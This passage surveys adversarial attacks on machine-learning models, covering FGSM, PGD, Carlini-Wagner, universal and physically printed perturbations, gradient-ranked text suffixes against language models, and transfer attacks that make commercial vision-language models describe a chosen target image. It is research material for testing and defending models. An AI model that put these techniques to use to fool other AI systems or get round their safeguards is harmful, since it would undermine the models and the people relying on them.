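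FGSM does even worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner allowed FGSM any $\varepsilon$, and it still reached a randomly chosen target class for only 2% of ImageNet images. An attack that repeated the same step with a small step size succeeded for 99%.

### Many steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

That repeated attack is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced. It starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

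$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping moves any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget, and also keeps it between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 1 and took $\min(\varepsilon + 4, 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which comes to 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They picked this number by rule of thumb, to let every pixel reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too slow.

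They also tried a targeted version that aims at the class the network considers least likely for the image. It was designed to produce more interesting mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane, but it also lowered accuracy the most. On samples of 102 images with a budget of 16, Inception v3 still classified 36.3% correctly after FGSM, 28.4% after the basic iterative method and 1.0% after the least-likely-class version.

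Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the basic iterative method is a form of projected gradient descent, a standard way to optimise a function under a constraint. Their version, which most researchers now mean by PGD, adds a random start and restarts:

1. Choose a random point within the budget around the image.
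2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Under the L-infinity norm this means clipping each value. Under the L2 norm it means shrinking a perturbation that is too long until its length is $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the answer.

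With $K$ steps and $R$ starts, PGD needs $KR$ gradients per image, where FGSM needs one.

### A worked example

Suppose that an image has only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that there are two classes. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one, and suppose that near the image

$$m = 0.5 + x_1 - 3x_1x_2.$$

The classifier is right as long as the margin $m$ is positive. The cross-entropy loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, rises whenever $m$ falls. The attacker therefore moves against the gradient of $m$, which is $\nabla m = (1 - 3x_2,\ -3x_1)$. The image is at $(0, 0)$, where $m = 0.5$, and the perturbation budget is $\varepsilon = 0.3$ under the L-infinity norm.

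At $(0, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$. FGSM therefore lowers $x_1$ by 0.3 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, since the sign of zero is zero. The result is $(-0.3, 0)$ with $m = 0.2$, and the classifier still classifies it correctly.

PGD with a step size of 0.1, started from the image itself to keep the arithmetic simple, goes as follows.

| Step | Gradient of $m$ before the step | Point after the step | $m$ |
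|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.40 |
| 2 | (1, 0.3) | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.24 |
| 3 | (1.3, 0.6) | (−0.3, −0.2) | 0.02 |
| 4 | (1.6, 0.9) | (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.07 |

The fourth step would have gone to $(-0.4, -0.3)$, but the projection brings $x_1$ back to −0.3. The margin is now negative, so the attack has succeeded. $x_2$ began to affect the margin as soon as $x_1$ moved away from zero, and only an attack that recomputed the gradient could detect this.

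For this classifier, an adversarial example exists at any budget above about 0.274, but FGSM finds one only above 0.5. Someone who tested the classifier with FGSM alone would think it almost twice as robust as it is.

PGD can fail here too. From a random start at $(0.2, 0.1)$, the first steps raise $x_2$, because that lowers the margin while $x_1$ is positive. After four steps the point is $(-0.2, 0.2)$ and $m$ is 0.42. The attack then has to lower $x_2$ again, and succeeds only at the ninth step. A tester who allows only four steps from that one start would wrongly report that the classifier is robust, when the attack would have succeeded with more steps or a few more starts.

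### How strong PGD is

The loss of a network with thousands of inputs, instead of two, could have many separate peaks, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD usually ends on a poor one. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, with perturbations nearly perpendicular to one another, but the final losses were close together, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD.

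Their results also show how much an attack's settings matter. One of their MNIST networks, which they had trained to resist attack, classified 95.6% of the digits correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. One run of 40 PGD steps reduced this to 93.2%. Twenty runs of 100 steps, which used 2,000 gradients per image, reduced it to 89.3% and found more than twice as many errors as FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. So a weak attack is often enough to show that a network is vulnerable, but high accuracy under a weak attack is no reason to think a network robust.

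The conjecture concerns attacks that use gradients, and it doesn't exclude isolated peaks that random starts are very unlikely to find. The experiments behind it used networks with informative gradients. If a network's gradient is zero everywhere within the budget, PGD never leaves its random start, however many steps it takes. Measured accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. Papernot and colleagues published their library partly because a high score might come from a robust model or from a badly implemented attack, and readers of a paper often couldn't tell which. The number of steps and restarts later settled much of the dispute over logit pairing, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, now makes some of these choices automatically.

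### The smallest perturbation: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner went back to the question that Szegedy and colleagues had asked, which was how small a perturbation can be and still produce a chosen wrong answer. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $f$ measures how far the image still is from the target class $t$:

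$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's logit, or 0 if it doesn't. For the picture of a cat with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and "dog" as the target, $f$ is 1.0. After the perturbation that changes the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, $f$ is 0, and the remaining search steps can make the perturbation smaller. With a positive $\kappa$, the attack continues until the target's logit is higher than every other logit by at least $\kappa$, which produces more confident mistakes.

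The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and it always succeeded above 1 but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write each value of the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and optimise $w$ instead.

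They chose the logit margin after comparing seven versions of $f$, including the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used. The trouble with cross-entropy comes from softmax. The gradient of the loss for the correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_i \left(F(x)_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\right)\nabla_x Z(x)_i,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $F(x)_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the sum nearly vanishes. Take logits of 250, 100 and 10. The probability of the second class is about $10^{-65}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, its sign is zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD moves. A targeted attack meets the same obstacle if the program computes the probabilities first and takes the logarithm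 afterwards. The gradient of the logit margin is simply $\nabla_x Z(x)_i - \nabla_x Z(x)_t$, where $i$ is the highest other class. No probability multiplies it, so it stays usable however confident the network is.

Logits of that size occurred in defensive distillation, a defence that seemed strong at the time. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, such as 100, before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, with its logits also divided by $T$. The defender removes the division when the second network goes into use, but training has compensated for it, so the logits are about $T$ times too large. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

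Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks, with L2 perturbations only somewhat larger than for undefended networks. Distillation was a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attack while adversarial examples still exist. Dividing the logits by $T$ again repaired the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

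The logit margin helps even when nothing rounds to zero. Between an image and its adversarial example, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near the image. In one measurement, the gradient of a probability-based objective was about $2^{-20}$ at the image and $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example. The search needs a very large $c$ to start moving, about a million for one such objective, but with the same $c$ the size of the perturbation then has almost no effect on the search. With the logit margin, both terms keep roughly the same weight throughout. On MNIST with random targets, the average L2 distortion was 3.47 with the margin and 4.35 with cross-entropy.

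The method needs changes for other norms. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest entry of $\delta$, so gradient descent lowers that entry until another becomes the largest, and the search oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold $\tau$, and lower $\tau$ by 10% whenever all entries are below it. To change as few pixels as possible, they run the L2 attack, hold the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and repeat until the attack fails.

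A more precise search takes longer. When Carlini and Wagner compared the objectives, they ran 20 rounds of the search for $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image, although most searches came close to their final result within 1,000 steps. No attack took more than a few minutes. The benefit over a simple iterative attack depends on the norm and the network. For random ImageNet targets under the L-infinity norm, the average perturbation needed was 0.006, compared with 0.01 for the iterative sign method. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were about equal. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network using PGD with the margin loss, its accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than under ordinary PGD. A logit margin thus mainly helps against networks that are extremely confident, and makes little difference on the others.

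### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a single perturbation $v$ could change a network's answer on most images. They required $\|v\| \le \xi$, where $\xi$ is the budget, and wanted the network to label $x + v$ differently from $x$ for at least a chosen share of images.

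The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a perturbation $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one by one. If the model gives $x_i + v$ the same label as $x_i$, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would move $x_i + v$ across a class boundary, adds it to $v$, and projects $v$ back into the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools the model on enough of the images. It computes the extra change with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes.

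They computed perturbations from 10,000 training images with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The share of images whose label changed ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. Even a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the label of more than 30% of the validation images on GoogLeNet. These are not quite error rates, because some of the changed labels were wrong to begin with.

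The classifier put most of the altered images in a few "dominant" classes, although the algorithm had no target class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the input space, which makes them easy to reach from many starting images. Processing the images in a different order produced a different perturbation that also worked and was nearly perpendicular to the first.

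Nearly all the computation is done in advance. An attacker can add the finished $v$ to a new image without computing any gradient, and so could use it on a live video stream. However, $v$ is less reliable than a perturbation made for one image, which almost always succeeds, and the attacker can't control which wrong label appears.

### Surviving a printer and a camera

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to print the picture or make an object and let a camera photograph it. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations still work after this. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped out the pictures and ran a classifier on them.

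FGSM was the least effective attack on image files but the most effective once the images were printed and photographed. With a budget of 16, the classifier's accuracy on FGSM images was 36.3% for the files and 36.4% for the photographs, compared with 79.8% for clean images photographed in the same way. For the least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose from 1.0% on files to 60.0% on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks rely on exact combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid few of the perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of those from iterative attacks.

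Iterative attacks can do better if the attacker includes the distortions in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their way of doing this expectation over transformation. They choose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations, rescaling, shifts, changes of lighting and noise, and look for the image $x'$ that maximises

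$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the target class, $d$ is a distance that approximates how different two colours look to people, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Nobody can compute the average over all transformations exactly. At each step, the attack therefore draws a random batch of them, computes the gradient through each one, and averages. The search drops changes that work only at one angle or size, because their gradients cancel or shrink in the average.

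Across 1,000 ImageNet images, each perturbed toward a random target label, Inception v3 gave the target label to an average of 96.4% of randomly transformed copies. Athalye and colleagues then treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as another transformation. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a linear combination of pixels in the object's texture, so the gradient with respect to the texture is easy to compute. Across 200 combinations of object and target, the average success rate was 83.4%.

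They also 3D-printed two objects, after adding camera noise and printing errors to the distribution. In 100 photographs of a turtle from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82%, some other wrong class in 16% and a turtle in 2%. It labelled a baseball as espresso in 59% of photographs and as a baseball in 10%. Without a perturbation, it recognised both objects every time.

A perturbation that has to work under more conditions must be larger. The average distance per pixel for the simulated 3D objects was about 100 times that for the flat images. The method penalises size through $\lambda$ instead of enforcing a fixed $\varepsilon$, so its success rates are not comparable with those of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. It makes a perturbation robust only to distortions that the attacker included and modelled well enough.

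*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returned to the printing test with budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255, without using a model of the printer and camera. Its attack computes the loss from the classifier's outputs on photographs of the printout. Gradients can't be computed through printing and photographing, so the attack uses a straight-through estimator, which treats those steps as if they left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. With this estimator, FGSM and PGD reduced accuracy on photographs to zero in many settings. The same images worked poorly when given to the classifier directly as files. The experiment used printouts of six images and one phone, so it is better evidence that small perturbations can survive printing than of how often they do in general.

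### Text

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255, but can't move a word slightly towards another word. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turn each token $a$ into a list of numbers $e_a$, its embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it will almost never produce the embedding of a real token.

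HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in 2017 for classifiers that read text character by character, uses the gradient to rank replacements instead. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_b - e_a) \cdot g.$$

One backward pass gives $g$ for every position in the text, and multiplying it by all the embeddings scores every possible single replacement. A text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 give a million candidates. The attacker runs the model on the best-scoring ones to measure their actual effect, makes the best replacement and, if necessary, repeats the process.

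The test is necessary because the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and replacing a token makes a large one. For example, suppose that $m$ is the margin from the worked example and that the current token has the embedding $(0, 0)$, where the gradient of $m$ is $(1, 0)$. Two candidate replacements have the embeddings $(-0.4, 0.4)$ and $(-0.3, -0.3)$. The estimate predicts that the first will lower the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 and that the second will lower it to 0.2, so an attacker who relied on it would choose the first. In fact the first raises the margin to 0.58, which makes the classifier more certain of the right answer, while the second lowers it to −0.07 and changes the answer.

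The perturbation budget also needs a different definition. Attackers usually limit the number of replacements and may require the new words to mean nearly the same as the old ones, since changing a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The model's new answer may then be correct, in which case the text is not an adversarial example.

Later attacks on language models use the same cycle of ranking and testing to choose a string of tokens that makes a certain output more likely when added after a user's text. These suffixes often look like gibberish to a person. The attack limits the suffix's position and length but doesn't try to hide it. It needs many more runs of the model than an image attack does, because each round must test a batch of candidates to find one improvement.

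## Perturbations that work on models the attacker cannot inspect

The attacks described so far compute gradients from the model's own parameters, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep secret. An attacker who wants to fool such a model can compute the gradients on a different model instead. This is a transfer attack, and it has three steps:

1. Choose one or more surrogate models whose parameters are available. The attacker can download them, or train them on answers collected from the victim (the model under attack).
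2. Compute a perturbation on the surrogates with a white-box method such as PGD.
3. Submit the perturbed image to the victim.

An attacker who uses downloaded surrogates doesn't have to query the victim model before submitting the final image, so the model's owner sees no unusual run of queries beforehand. But the attacker can't tell in advance whether the image will work, because a perturbation that fools the surrogate every time may have no effect on the victim model.

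### Early evidence

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used a surrogate model to evade a malware detector. That same year, Szegedy and colleagues found that many perturbations computed for one neural network also fooled networks that had a different architecture or were trained on a different part of the data.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using surrogates trained on the answers to 800 queries. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google one 88.94%.

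Digits are an easy case, since there are only ten classes and the images are simple. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer between ImageNet classifiers. Untargeted perturbations transferred easily, but targeted ones almost never made the second model give the chosen label. Computing a perturbation on several networks at once made targeted transfer much more common. Some of the resulting images also misled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data the attackers did not know.

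### Why perturbations transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that follows one model's gradient also affects another model. Slight similarity can be enough, for the same reason that an outdated gradient can still work. Suppose the victim is the earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 weights of equal size, and 52% of a surrogate's weights have the same sign as the victim's. With a budget of 16/255, a perturbation computed on the surrogate still moves the victim's score by about 3.8, enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to about 30%.

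The two models' gradients in this example are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were also almost perpendicular. Aligned gradients could still explain why attacks transfer, because in so many dimensions a tiny shared component can be enough. The example also shows why transfer attacks tend to use large budgets, since with a budget of 1/255, the same perturbation would move the victim's score by only 0.24.

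In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found about 25 mutually perpendicular directions in which a given input could be perturbed to produce a wrong answer. Two different models shared a large part of the space that these directions span, and the boundaries between classes also lay close together in different models. However, they also constructed cases in which vulnerable models did not share adversarial examples, so whether perturbations transfer depends on the data and the models.

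The shared directions most likely arise because models trained on similar pictures learn the same non-robust features. When Nakkiran computed perturbations to avoid patterns that other networks recognise, they hardly transferred.

This also explains the difference between targeted and untargeted transfer. An untargeted attack only needs the boundary of the correct class to be in roughly the same place in both models. A targeted attack also needs the same class to lie beyond that boundary. If that class is "teapot" in the surrogate but "vase" in the victim, an attack aimed at "teapot" makes the victim output "vase", which is enough for an untargeted attack but not a targeted one.

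### Making transfer more likely

A long search on one surrogate can produce a perturbation that exploits quirks no other model has, much as a model can memorise its training data. Most techniques for improving transfer are designed to prevent this.

Momentum, which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), makes each step depend on the earlier gradients as well as the current one. The attack keeps a running total

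$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\|_1}$$

and moves along $\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$. The constant $\mu$ sets how much the past counts, and dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) stops one large gradient from dominating. Directions that keep recurring add up, while those that appear at a single step have little influence.

Input augmentation changes the image before each gradient computation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, resized the image at random and padded its edges. The method resembles expectation over transformation, which keeps a perturbation effective when it is photographed. In input augmentation, the changes stand in for differences between models, on the assumption that a perturbation that works on many versions of the image depends less on one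 model's exact response.

Using an ensemble of surrogates serves the same purpose more directly. The attacker adds up the losses of several models and follows the gradient of the sum, so a perturbation that exploits only one model raises the sum only a little.

Vision-language models need a further change, because they answer in free text and have no fixed list of classes to aim at. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called features, and a connecting layer passes these to a language model. The attacker can therefore choose a target image $x_t$, such as a photograph of a cat, and make the features of the perturbed image resemble those of the target:

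$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} 1 - \cos\left(f(x + \delta), f(x_t)\right),$$

where $f$ is a surrogate encoder and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. If the victim's encoder responds in a similar way, its language model receives the features of a cat and describes a cat. The attacker needs only the encoder for this, which is much cheaper to run than a whole vision-language model.

### Making commercial models describe another picture

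Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test of this approach in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model.) They paired 1,000 source images with 1,000 target photographs and computed a perturbation for each pair in 300 steps of 1/255, with a budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, the image encoder DINOv2, and a small vision-language model, InternVL3-1B.

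Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches features at two levels. An encoder produces one list of features for the whole image and one for each small square patch. The attack groups the patches of each image into 10 clusters and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between cluster $i$ of the perturbed image and cluster $j$ of the target. The loss for one surrogate is

$$1 - \cos\left(f(x + \delta), f(x_t)\right) + 2\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}(1 - S_{ij}),$$

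where $P_{ij}$ is the weight that the attack gives to matching cluster $i$ with cluster $j$.

The weights come from optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. The strict version must match every cluster in full, so the attack would have to pair a patch of sky with something even if the target shows a kitchen. Jia and colleagues relax this requirement for clusters with no good counterpart by making the penalty for leaving a cluster unmatched proportional to its best similarity. Two clusters with best similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 would get penalties of about 0.29 and 0.11, so the attack can largely ignore the second.

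At each step, the attack makes five copies of the image at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the original brightness. It also multiplies each colour channel by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. It averages the gradients from all the copies and all the surrogates, then updates the image using the sign of that average. Five copies, five surrogates and 300 steps require 7,500 encoder gradients per pair of images.

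To score the attack, Jia and colleagues asked the victim to describe the perturbed image and the target image in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. They ran seven earlier attacks on the same pairs:

- Chain of Attack updates the perturbation using both images and text.
- AnyAttack trains a network to generate perturbations.
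- AdvDiffVLM uses an image-generating diffusion model.
- M-Attack matches random crops of the two images, and M-Attack-v2 refines this with finer details.
- FOA is the earlier version of IAU-FOA.
- MPCAttack combines features from different kinds of encoders.

| Attack | Six open models | Six commercial models | Five newer commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.2% | 0.1% | not tested |
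| AnyAttack | 1.2% | 0.6% | not tested |
| AdvDiffVLM | 28.9% | 15.9% | not tested |
| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | not tested |
| FOA | 63.4% | 39.7% | not tested |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Success on the six older commercial models ranged from 67.2% for GPT-5.4 to 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models, where the attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of pairs. The rates were 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average fell mostly because of the GPT models, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than the two older Gemini models. The 66.7% average is the better guide to how the attack would do on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers chose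 the attack's settings by trying them on the six older models.

The open models are a less demanding test because one of the surrogates, InternVL3-1B, is a smaller version of two of the victims. The attack had its highest success rate, 91.0%, on one of those two, InternVL3-14B. The commercial models have no known relationship of this kind to the surrogates, though nobody outside the companies can rule out that some of their encoders resemble CLIP.

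In further tests on 100 pairs, the full attack succeeded on 85.5%, averaged over the six commercial models. Success fell to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour, and to 69.2% without patch matching. The strict version of optimal transport gave 81.2%. Running the attack for 100 steps gave 69.5% and for 400 steps gave 82.5%, so searching longer on the surrogates did not help beyond 300 steps.

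The smaller differences may be due to chance. IAU-FOA adjusts the weight of each surrogate as the attack proceeds, and Jia and colleagues credit this with a gain of 5.5 points over equal weights. But random weights also beat equal ones, by 81.7% to 80.0%. The adjustment is also mild, since a surrogate whose similarity score has just risen by 10% gets only about 10% more weight than one whose score hasn't changed. Jia and colleagues also prove that optimal transport can help a perturbation transfer, but the proof depends on assumptions about the victim's gradients that nobody can check on a closed model.

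Jia and colleagues used the same 100 pairs to test six defences that alter an image before the model receives it. The attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. JPEG compression reduced it only to 80.3%, while DISCO, a neural network trained to clean perturbed images, reduced it to 58.7%. An attacker who knew of a defence could include it among the changes made during the search, and would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest. Jia and colleagues don't report how much the defences worsen models' descriptions of ordinary images.

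The 68.8% and the 75.0% in the table are not comparable, because the 100 pairs were easier than the 1,000. MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2 also did about 10 points better on the 100 pairs, so the higher scores there can't be due to the settings chosen for IAU-FOA.

### What counts as success

GPT-4o's instructions reserve ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, so a cat on a sofa and a cat in a garden could count as a match. A success therefore means that the victim model named roughly the right subject, not that it described the target picture accurately.

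Even so, a lenient judge can't explain most of the 75%. Chain of Attack succeeded on only 0.1% of pairs with the same judge and threshold, so GPT-4o very rarely gives 0.5 to unrelated descriptions. The successes also weren't confined to pairs that already looked alike. On the commercial models, the average CLIP similarity between source and target was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones.

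It is less clear whether people would notice the perturbations, since Jia and colleagues did not ask anyone to look at the images. They report image-quality scores for three examples, with an average structural similarity of 0.769, where 1 means identical. A budget of 16/255 can leave visible texture in smooth areas such as sky or skin. A person glancing at the picture would still recognise the original subject, but someone looking for tampering might notice it.

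Thresholds also differ between papers. Li and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2025 paper on M-Attack that it succeeds over 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for GPT-4o, 91.2%, but counts any similarity above 0.3 as a success. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, which used a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack succeeded on only 21.9% of pairs for GPT-5.4. Both the threshold and the model changed, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is four times as robust as GPT-4o.

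### One perturbation for many images

IAU-FOA computes a new perturbation for every pair of images. Lu and colleagues asked whether a single perturbation could make a commercial model describe any image as the same chosen target. This is harder than making the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which had no target and were tested mainly on classifiers whose parameters the attackers had.

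Perturbations made for particular images rarely work on other images. On GPT-4o, the FOA attack succeeded on 93.0% of the images used to make its perturbations, but on only 3.3% of new images when Lu and colleagues reused those perturbations. A perturbation can apparently work by adding to shadows or textures in one image that other images lack.

Lu and colleagues therefore computed each perturbation on 20 images together and tested it on 30 others, for 100 targets. They compared each image with several crops of the target instead of one, because a single random crop may miss the subject and send the search in a useless direction. If the crops are independent, averaging over $m$ of them divides the variance of the gradient by $m$. They also gave more weight to the parts of an image that already somewhat resembled the target.

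They also replaced the usual blank start with a perturbation learned from many targets. To find it, they repeatedly ran short attacks on a few targets and moved the starting perturbation towards the average of the results. From this start, 50 rounds of the search gave 54.7% success against GPT-4o on new images, compared with 52.0% after 300 rounds from a blank start.

The full method succeeded on 61.7% of new images for GPT-4o, 56.7% for Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% for Claude. An adapted version of the older universal attack succeeded on 38.0%, 36.8% and 8.7% for the same models. The search needed varied images. When it used only two, the perturbation succeeded on 9.0% of new images for GPT-4o, although it worked on 95.0% of the images it was made from.

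These rates use the 0.3 threshold, which is loose, as a count of keywords shows. Each target had three keywords, and GPT-4o's descriptions of the new images contained at least one of them in 52.0% of cases but all three in only 9.9%, so the perturbation seldom conveys the whole target scene.

Claude's low rate is hard to interpret. When Lu and colleagues attacked a Claude model using FOA with a separate perturbation for each image, the attack succeeded on 18.0% of images. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, FOA succeeded on 47.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, despite the stricter threshold, and did better on them than on the GPT and Gemini models. The newer Claude models may be more vulnerable, or the different surrogates may match Claude's encoder better. If the surrogates explain the difference, the earlier low rate resulted from a poor choice of surrogates and is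 little evidence of Claude's robustness.

### When perturbations fail to transfer

An attack can lose most of its effect if it uses the wrong surrogate. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted attacks on LLaVA, an open vision-language model whose vision encoder is a CLIP model called ViT-L/14. Their own attack succeeded on 55.4% of images when they used the same encoder as the surrogate. The success rate was 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP (another encoder trained on images and captions), and 19.6% with DINOv2.

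Zhang and colleagues think this happens because models rely on different parts of an image. For each model, they ranked the patches of an image by importance and took the top 20%. They divided the number of patches in both models' selections by the number in at least one. For LLaVA and its CLIP encoder, the result was 0.112. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.111, so the patches that matter to the encoder barely help predict which ones LLaVA used to write its answer.

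A map of the patches that CLIP associates with a caption of the image did better, with an overlap of 0.223. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses such maps to concentrate the perturbation on the regions that match the caption, and pushes those regions' features away from their original values. On Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder is not a CLIP model, the attack succeeded on 39.0% of images, compared with 31.4% for VT-Attack, the best earlier method.

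Much of this gain may come from a more generous budget. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 8/255, but their formula fixes only the average over all pixels. If the attack spreads 20% of the budget evenly and puts the rest on a quarter of the image, pixels in that quarter can change by up to 27.2/255. When they gave every pixel the same limit, their attack succeeded on 48.8% of images for LLaVA, 31.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% for InternVL3. VT-Attack scored 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%, so aiming at the right regions seems to help mainly by letting the attack change them more.

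The choice of surrogates made a larger difference on commercial models. With one CLIP surrogate, the attack succeeded on at most about 20% of images for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, even with a budget of 16/255. With three CLIP surrogates, random changes to the input and a budget of 8/255, it succeeded on 80.0% of images for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4. The attack counted as successful if a judge model considered the description wrong for the original image, which is easier to achieve than a description of a chosen target. Four judge models agreed with one another about 90% of the time on a sample of 100 images, but people might judge differently.

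Attacks that optimise a perturbation through a whole vision-language model, instead of its encoder alone, can fit that model too closely. Perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed this way on BLIP-2 succeeded on 84.4% of images against BLIP-2 itself, but on only 28.4% against LLaVA and 23.0% against InternVL3.

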